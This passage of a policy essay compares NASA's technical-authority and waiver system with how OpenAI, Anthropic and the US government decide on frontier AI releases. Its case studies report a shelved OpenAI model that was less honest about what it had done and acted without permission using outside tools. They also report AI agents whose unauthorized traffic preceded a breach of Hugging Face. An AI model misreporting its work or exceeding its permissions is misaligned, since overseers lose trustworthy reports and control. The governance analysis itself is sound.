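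| Who recommends? | Technical authorities and others at the readiness review | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the capability report* | Not specified |
| Who decides? | Program manager accepts the risk; headquarters approves the launch | CEO or designee | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer* | A corporate governance body |
| Who may overrule? | Higher officials, up to the Administrator | Board | Not specified; board and Trust hear first* | Not specified |
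| Who may grant an exception? | The authority that owns the requirement | No waiver procedure; CEO accepts residual risk | Not specified for one model; board can change the policy* | Not specified |
| Who pays the safety staff? | Centers and headquarters pay the technical authorities | CEO or designee provides resources | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees resources* | Not specified |
| What does it publish? | Rules, and some decisions and dissents | Test results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | Risk reports and a safety roadmap | Framework and model reports |

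The biggest gap is that OpenAI has nothing like NASA's waivers. NASA keeps a record of each waiver request, but OpenAI's CEO can accept a risk in the same decision that releases the model. OpenAI's framework does allow one kind of exception in advance. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

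The documents also leave out much of what NASA's dissent procedure covers. OpenAI employees can report possible violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in early 2026 and let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. But an engineer can think a release is unwise without believing that it breaks a rule, and NASA's procedure would take that objection up to the Administrator.

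### Advisers who cannot delay, and a board that can

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is weaker than a NASA technical authority, which can hold up a decision by declining to concur. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the advisory group, and under the company's framework the group does not have the ability to "filibuster", so it cannot stop a decision by staying silent. The leaders also appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who settles disagreements within the group.

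Outsiders also have difficulty judging the group's independence. OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the framework in April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The article also reported that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, chaired the board's Safety and Security Committee and that CEO Sam Altman had left the committee.

OpenAI's safety committee has the strongest formal power of any body inside the three companies. In September 2024, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that the committee could delay launches over safety concerns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware gave its role more weight in October 2025 by including it in their agreements with OpenAI about the company's restructuring. Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterward that the committee could request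 delays until the company met certain conditions, but he would not say whether it had ever done so.

On paper, OpenAI's board has more power than NASA's engineers had, because it can overrule the company's CEO. Christopher Scolese and Bryan O'Connor could not overrule Administrator Michael Griffin in 2006. But OpenAI does not need the committee's approval for each release. A technical authority can block a waiver by refusing to sign it, whereas the board has to notice a problem and act, so its power depends on what OpenAI's managers tell it and when.

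Anthropic's Trust has gained influence over information but not over model releases. Since April 2026, it has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. The approval requirement makes it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer, but a critical review does not by itself hold back a model.

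The people who run the tests matter as much as those who read the results. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. President Greg Brockman defended the reorganization as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development," CTech reported. Griffin had made a similar argument for moving technical authority into NASA's engineering departments. Closer contact probably gives testers better access to a model during training, but it also gives them more reason to share the developers' assumptions and deadlines.

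### Testing against a launch date

The best-known case of compressed testing is OpenAI's GPT-4o. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fit the model's main safety tests into a single week to meet a launch date that May. Employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the Preparedness team acknowledged that this was not the best way to do the testing. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

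Anthropic disclosed a small contrasting case from the same year. It finished one round of tests three days after the deadline in its own policy because its staff wanted more time to draw out the model's full abilities. It then lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The change was a reasonable response to a bad deadline, but it also relaxed a safety rule that the company had broken. Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.

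In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to do testing that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months for that model, while some testers of the newer o3 model had less than a week. OpenAI argued that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Its *Preparedness Framework*, published a few days later, called for tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, and for occasional deeper studies to check those tests.

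Automation may well explain part of the reduction in testing time. A computer can run thousands of questions overnight, so fewer days do not always mean less evidence. Time matters more for open-ended work, in which an expert tries something, studies the answer and tries again. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from people with a stake in the matter, including anonymous testers who wanted more time and a company defending its product.

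The GPT-4o case is more serious because the launch date was set before the test results were in. A bad result in the last few days would have forced someone to choose between acting on the evidence and keeping to an announced plan. NASA's managers faced the same choice about the foam in October 2002.

### OpenAI's rules meet a Critical model

In August 2026, early results suggested that Astra, a coming OpenAI model, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in the company's framework. The framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In 2025, the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

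On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. Heath reported that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra and the Hugging Face incident, and described work to secure the company's research systems and monitor its models' written reasoning. But Axios reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework at the time. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold, and set out the stronger safeguards it would need.

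Crossing a threshold had visible consequences, which counts in the framework's favor. Its weakness is that OpenAI had to work out what "adequate" meant while a finished or nearly finished model was waiting. The company that wanted to release Astra also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided whether the model had passed. After Columbia, NASA's investigators wanted people outside the shuttle program to set the standards and decide whether they had been met.

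### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The original report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), gives the fullest account of the reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But compared with the previous version, it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more prone to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

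OpenAI delayed its latest model over security concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The researchers' objections helped stop a product that was days or weeks from launch, whereas the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing could not get their request past middle managers.

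That does not mean an independent authority vetoed the release. Under the framework, Altman or a designee could stop it, and the board could have reversed a decision to go ahead. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. The accounts credit OpenAI and its researchers, not the board's committee. Managers seem to have agreed with their safety staff, as NASA's did about Starliner in August 2024, so the case is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had disagreed.

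It is also unclear which rule the model broke. The framework sets thresholds for three dangers, and deception and acting without permission are not among them. They could still have undermined the safety argument for a model with dangerous cyber abilities, because OpenAI may rely on evidence that such a model follows instructions and shows little sign of deception. If they did, the framework required more work before release. Otherwise, OpenAI applied a stricter standard than it had published, which is good for safety but means outsiders cannot tell whether the next model has met that standard.

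OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work or uses services they have not approved. The decision would have been stronger evidence of restraint if the model had been excellent for its users but dangerous to other people.

The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, staff use and public release, and said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month, so the shelved version left a gap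 of less than ten weeks.

### Anthropic's two pauses

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced two different kinds of delay on November 30. The first was to training. The company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

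Anthropic's CEO also announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

Anthropic's managers appear to have made these decisions voluntarily, and the announcement did not attribute either delay to the Trust or to an outside reviewer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. After the policy was rewritten, Anthropic added a sentence saying it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. That freedom allowed Amodei to act before anything had gone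 wrong, but it also lets Anthropic end a voluntary pause when it chooses.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both can be right, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead while barely slowing an industry whose other members keep working. The forecast also does not measure how useful better security might be if someone tried to steal the model.

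Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants legislation to require them, and he wrote that a White House accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry. These evaluators could notice problems that managers had not reported, but access alone would not oblige a company to wait for their agreement before releasing a model. NASA found this with Starliner, when it could inspect Boeing's data but not direct the work.

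### When the government says no

The US government provided the clearest case in 2026 of someone stopping a release against a developer's wishes. In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1.

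In late June, before Anthropic had restored its models, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI limited the initial release. Although this was formally a request, OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products and had good reason to agree. Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, which seems fair.

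In these cases the government had more power over a release than any safety official inside the companies is known to have used. Anthropic's CEO did not have the option Griffin had with STS-121, to accept the risk and proceed. But a technical authority also owns written requirements, so that a program's managers know what they have to fix, and gives reasons that someone higher up can review. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether officials based their decisions on test results, trade policy or something else.

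Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that breaks the rules or poses a serious risk, and can fine a developer that does not comply. These powers, which the Act scheduled to begin in August 2026, do not require a developer to get the Commission's approval before release.

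## Does NASA's arrangement suit AI release decisions?

The case for giving AI developers a technical authority like NASA's rests on four claims:

1. Commercial deadlines distort judgments about whether a model is ready for release.
2. An authority that has its own budget and owns the safety requirements reduces this distortion.
3. NASA's record shows that it does.
4. AI developers resemble NASA in the ways that matter.

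Writers who compare the two usually defend only some of these claims and tend to cite the Challenger accident rather than the reforms after Columbia. Pike (2025), for example, concluded from Challenger that governments should regulate AI before a disaster forces them to. That conclusion doesn't address who should have authority inside a company.

### Do deadlines distort release decisions?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition among AI developers has reversed the burden of proof, as the launch schedule did at NASA. Each model released without a catastrophe also makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next one, much as each safe shuttle landing made it harder to demand stricter treatment of foam strikes.

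Their evidence includes the departures of safety researchers and revisions to companies' safety frameworks. They admit that the same evidence would fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest telling the two apart by checking what prompts the revisions. A company that is learning should change its rules in response to new safety information, while one whose standards are eroding should change them in response to competitors. They have not yet checked, and some changes, such as Anthropic's longer interval between tests, would be hard to classify.

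Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) reports that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed the company's decisions, a claim that is hard to reconcile with its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. But investors and customers mostly punish faults they can see. A model that pleases millions of people but helps one of them make a weapon could sell well until the weapon is used. Deadlines are therefore most likely to distort judgments about rare, severe harms, which are the main concern of safety frameworks.

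### Would a separate authority help?

In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded a team that had studied how to control very capable AI. Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* that this was probably healthy. He wrote that a separate safety team acts like an internal regulator, so product engineers come to see it as an opponent and discount its legitimate warnings. He thought this had happened before both shuttle accidents, when NASA ignored safety teams' concerns about the foam and the booster seals that failed on Challenger. A commenter on the post replied that this was a reason to listen to safety teams rather than do without them.

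Both accounts get Columbia partly wrong. The Board found that NASA's safety staff were largely silent during the flight, and the people who pressed for pictures of the shuttle were engineers without a safety role. The accident is therefore poor evidence that separate teams provoke hostility, and better evidence that a separate safety office achieves little without its own expertise. Ball also accepted that some central oversight was essential, which leaves room for a technical authority. A company can make all its engineers responsible for safety while allowing only a few people to relax a limit.

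Ball also worries that separate teams can concentrate on compliance and miss new dangers, as he thinks happened before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. This worry is harder to answer, because a technical authority can enforce only the requirements that somebody thought to write.

Schuett proposes that AI developers set up internal audit, a team that checks how well a company manages its risks and reports to the board instead of to senior managers. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These studies do not show that auditors caused the improvement, because well-run companies may be more willing to pay for auditors. They are also evidence about independence rather than authority, because internal auditors do not set requirements or approve exceptions. Schuett warns that senior managers often find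 informal ways to influence internal auditors.

Even a reviewer with independence and power may not act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Does NASA's record show this?

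NASA has not lost a crew since Columbia, but this is weak evidence that technical authority works. The shuttle had two fatal accidents in its first 113 flights and none in its last 22. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have been about 68 percent. NASA also changed the tank, added cameras and inspected the heat protection in orbit, so nobody can isolate the effect of technical authority.

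NASA created its headquarters safety office after the Challenger accident, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". This supports the view that a safety office without control over requirements or safety staff is not enough, but it does not show that an office with such control would be.

Writers on AI sometimes describe NASA as stricter than it was. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a single "no-go" holds a rocket launch. That is roughly how the final countdown poll works, but NASA launched STS-121 despite two no-gos at the readiness review. A forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, praises the Moon program for never redefining a milestone to suit the schedule, but NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in 1968 partly because the lunar lander that the mission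 was supposed to test was late.

Starliner is evidence for both sides. Roberto, who had studied Columbia's last flight with two colleagues, thought many of the same problems had recurred, including experts' difficulty expressing dissent. But the technical authorities got their extra analysis before NASA decided how to bring the crew home. Supporters of the comparison can fairly claim that independent engineers at NASA got their objections heard by the people in charge, though they cannot point to an accident that the authority is known to have prevented.

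### Are AI developers like NASA?

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI is not so new that engineers must reinvent safety from scratch, and that AI safety depends on organizations, culture and money as much as safety in older industries does. However, in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that NASA knows a great deal about what happens inside its systems and that AI developers do not. LessWrong's *High Reliability Organizations* adds that AI companies differ from organizations such as nuclear plants in their feedback loops and the work they do, which limits what they can borrow.

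These views are compatible. AI developers have deadlines and hierarchies, as NASA does, so their managers can face similar pressures. But an independent authority can enforce only what engineers know how to specify and measure. NASA could calculate the load on a booster ring and compare it with the ring's strength. AI developers have few such numbers, and Barkett and colleagues point out that where no mature standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline. A technical authority's standards might then do little more than describe what companies already do.

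Supporters can reply that somebody at each company already sets the limits and interprets the results. Vague limits are easier to interpret loosely than precise ones, so it matters more who controls them. This is a good argument for moving control away from the product's managers, though doing so would not improve the limits.

The timing of decisions also differs. NASA committed itself at liftoff, whereas a company releases a model in stages, and its own staff may use it long before customers do. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks largely missed the risks of this internal use. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from the AI agents that later breached Hugging Face, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit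 in July. A review held just before public release would have come too late.

Staged release has one advantage over a launch. If a company runs a model only on its own computers, it can offer the model to a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw it. It loses that option if it publishes the model's weights.

Models also change after release, as developers add tools and users find ways around the safeguards. Gomez and colleagues therefore expect test results to go out of date quickly. They estimate that a major release comes roughly every 110 days, close to the rate at which NASA planned to fly the shuttle after 2006. But NASA kept flying the same few orbiters, while each new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

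### Proposals for authority inside a company

Several writers want AI developers to adopt parts of this arrangement, though few propose an office that controls the requirements. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett applied a framework common in banking, in which the people who build the product manage its risks, a second group advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. Gomez and colleagues would have the auditors examine "release gates" and "override controls" as well as the models. They present this as one way to meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking their risk management and reporting to the board.

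Another proposal is to appoint a chief risk officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the median company zero on this measure. Anthropic scored 75 percent because its Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant training and release decisions. But the officer shared those decisions with the chief executive, so the job was closer to a senior manager's than to an independent engineer's.

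Barkett and colleagues go further and call for a safety organization that can delay or halt a release, and that managers under pressure to ship cannot overrule. Rosenbacke and colleagues would put an independent supervisor inside each company, with the power to stop training runs above a stated size, the release of models above a stated capability, and the use of AI agents outside a sandbox. Three of them work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

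| Arrangement | Who owns the safety requirements? | Can it stop a release? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's technical authority | The authority | It can block a waiver until a higher official overrules it | NASA's centers and headquarters |
| Internal audit (Schuett) | The company's managers and board | No, but it can warn the board | The company |
| Separate safety organization (Barkett and colleagues) | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
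| Embedded supervisor (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | An outside body defines a completed review | Yes, for listed actions | A fund shared by participating companies |

The last two proposals give reviewers more power than NASA's engineers have. Internal audit gives reviewers less, because auditors would report a bad exception only after someone else had approved it.

### A narrow failure two weeks before launch

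Suppose a company's framework requires its safeguards to stop at least 98 percent of skilled attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Two weeks before launch, testers make 500 attempts and 14 succeed, but the framework allows only 10. Improving the safeguards would take three weeks and repeating the test another week, so the launch would be two weeks late. A competitor plans to release a similar model in the meantime.

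The result is ambiguous because the model may be just within the limit or at twice the limit. If the attempts are independent and the safeguards let 2 percent through, testers would still see 14 or more successes about 13 percent of the time. If the safeguards let 4 percent through, testers would see 14 or fewer about 10 percent of the time.

Suppose the product group funds the safety team, and the head of the product controls the requirement a model must meet for release. The team recommends a delay. The head of the product instead lowers the requirement to 97 percent for this release, much as a shuttle manager lowered the requirement for Columbia's booster rings. The model now passes and launches on schedule, and the chief executive may hear only that it met the requirement. A cautious product head would have waited, but the team had no power to force a delay.

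In this version, a warrant holder controls the limit. The warrant holder is a named expert on biological misuse, whom the company pays from a central fund. The product head has to ask the expert for a waiver, and the expert refuses because the true rate could be 4 percent. The product head can then accept the delay or appeal to the chief executive. Nobody can quietly change the limit, but the expert relies on testers who also work for the product group. If three models are due that month, the expert may become a bottleneck. A replacement would be hard to find, since Schuett thinks few people have experience of both AI and auditing.

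Under **line authority with appeal to the top**, the head of a safety engineering department that runs its own tests controls the limit. The department's engineers study the 14 successes and find that 11 used the same trick, which they can block within days. The department head still refuses a waiver for general release, but agrees to a trial with 200 vetted customers and with biology questions switched off. The product head appeals to the chief executive, who can accept the trial or launch in full and has to explain the decision in writing. This design produces the best evidence of the four, though the department's staff know that the company depends on the product's sales.

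Under a **true veto**, nobody in the company can overrule the person responsible for the limit. The launch waits for a successful test, even if the chief executive is worried about the competitor. But a veto does not make the results of 500 attempts more informative, and it may hold back a model that was already within the limit. Managers who expect a refusal also have more reason to influence the rules beforehand, by choosing an easier test or writing 95 percent into the next framework.

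Moving from the first design to the second changes the most, because the product head loses control of the limit. A veto changes the outcome only if the chief executive would have overruled the objection. None of the four designs would delay the competitor, and none would stop the company's staff from using the model in the meantime unless the limit also applied to internal use.

### What a company could copy

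A company could easily adopt the rule that product managers may not relax their own safety limits. It could also record every request for an exception, answer every formal dissent in writing, and take decisions about safety staff's pay and promotion away from the product group. None of this requires a mature science of AI, and a company can publish who holds each power without revealing how its models work. The main argument against these measures is that they could slow releases. Schuett accepts that an internal audit could have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months, although he thinks the delay might have been in OpenAI's own interest. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise a subtler problem, which is that people whose names are on the record may choose the decision that is easiest to defend.

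Other parts of NASA's arrangement would need to change. Safety limits would need expiry dates, because a test that was demanding in January may be easy to pass or evade by June. The readiness review would have to take place before staff use a model, at each wider release, and after major changes. Barkett and colleagues want each step to require positive evidence of safety, not just a lack of proof that the model is dangerous. Companies will object that constant reviews could occupy the few experts who might otherwise improve safeguards. A sensible compromise would be to reserve full reviews for models near a dangerous threshold.

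Appeals would also have to go beyond the chief executive, who answers mainly to a board and investors. NASA's Administrator, by contrast, is overseen by Congress and a statutory safety panel. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that OpenAI's directors must put the company's mission ahead of stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. This protection is useful, but the directors still depend on what managers tell them. Congressional oversight was also imperfect, since Congress had added to the pressure on NASA's schedule before the Columbia accident.

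Astronauts can consent to the risks of a flight, but an AI company cannot get consent from everyone whom a misused model might kill. A government could decide on the public's behalf, but only for people within its borders. This lack of consent makes independent authority more important for AI than for spaceflight. It is also a reason to place the final decision outside the company, whereas NASA keeps it inside the agency.

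NASA also had no competitor ready to fly the same dangerous shuttle if NASA grounded it. An AI developer that holds back a model may lose customers without making the world much safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops take effect only when a set number of companies have signed. Their plan would protect the first company to agree, but they accept that only a law could bind a company that refused to sign.

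Several proposals would put such a power outside the companies. According to The Decoder, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for an agency, patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block or withdraw dangerous models. A 2026 opinion article in Fortune supported the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress under which licensed outside experts would judge whether companies' safety frameworks work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress create a safety board for a single national AI project. The board would rule on technical safety and leave strategy to others, much as Griffin separated engineering standards from a mission's goals.

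The details of such a law would determine who has the burden of proof. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analyzed a framework that would require a government evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block a model, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could release it. Like the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, an understaffed agency would still be looking for evidence when the decision went ahead.
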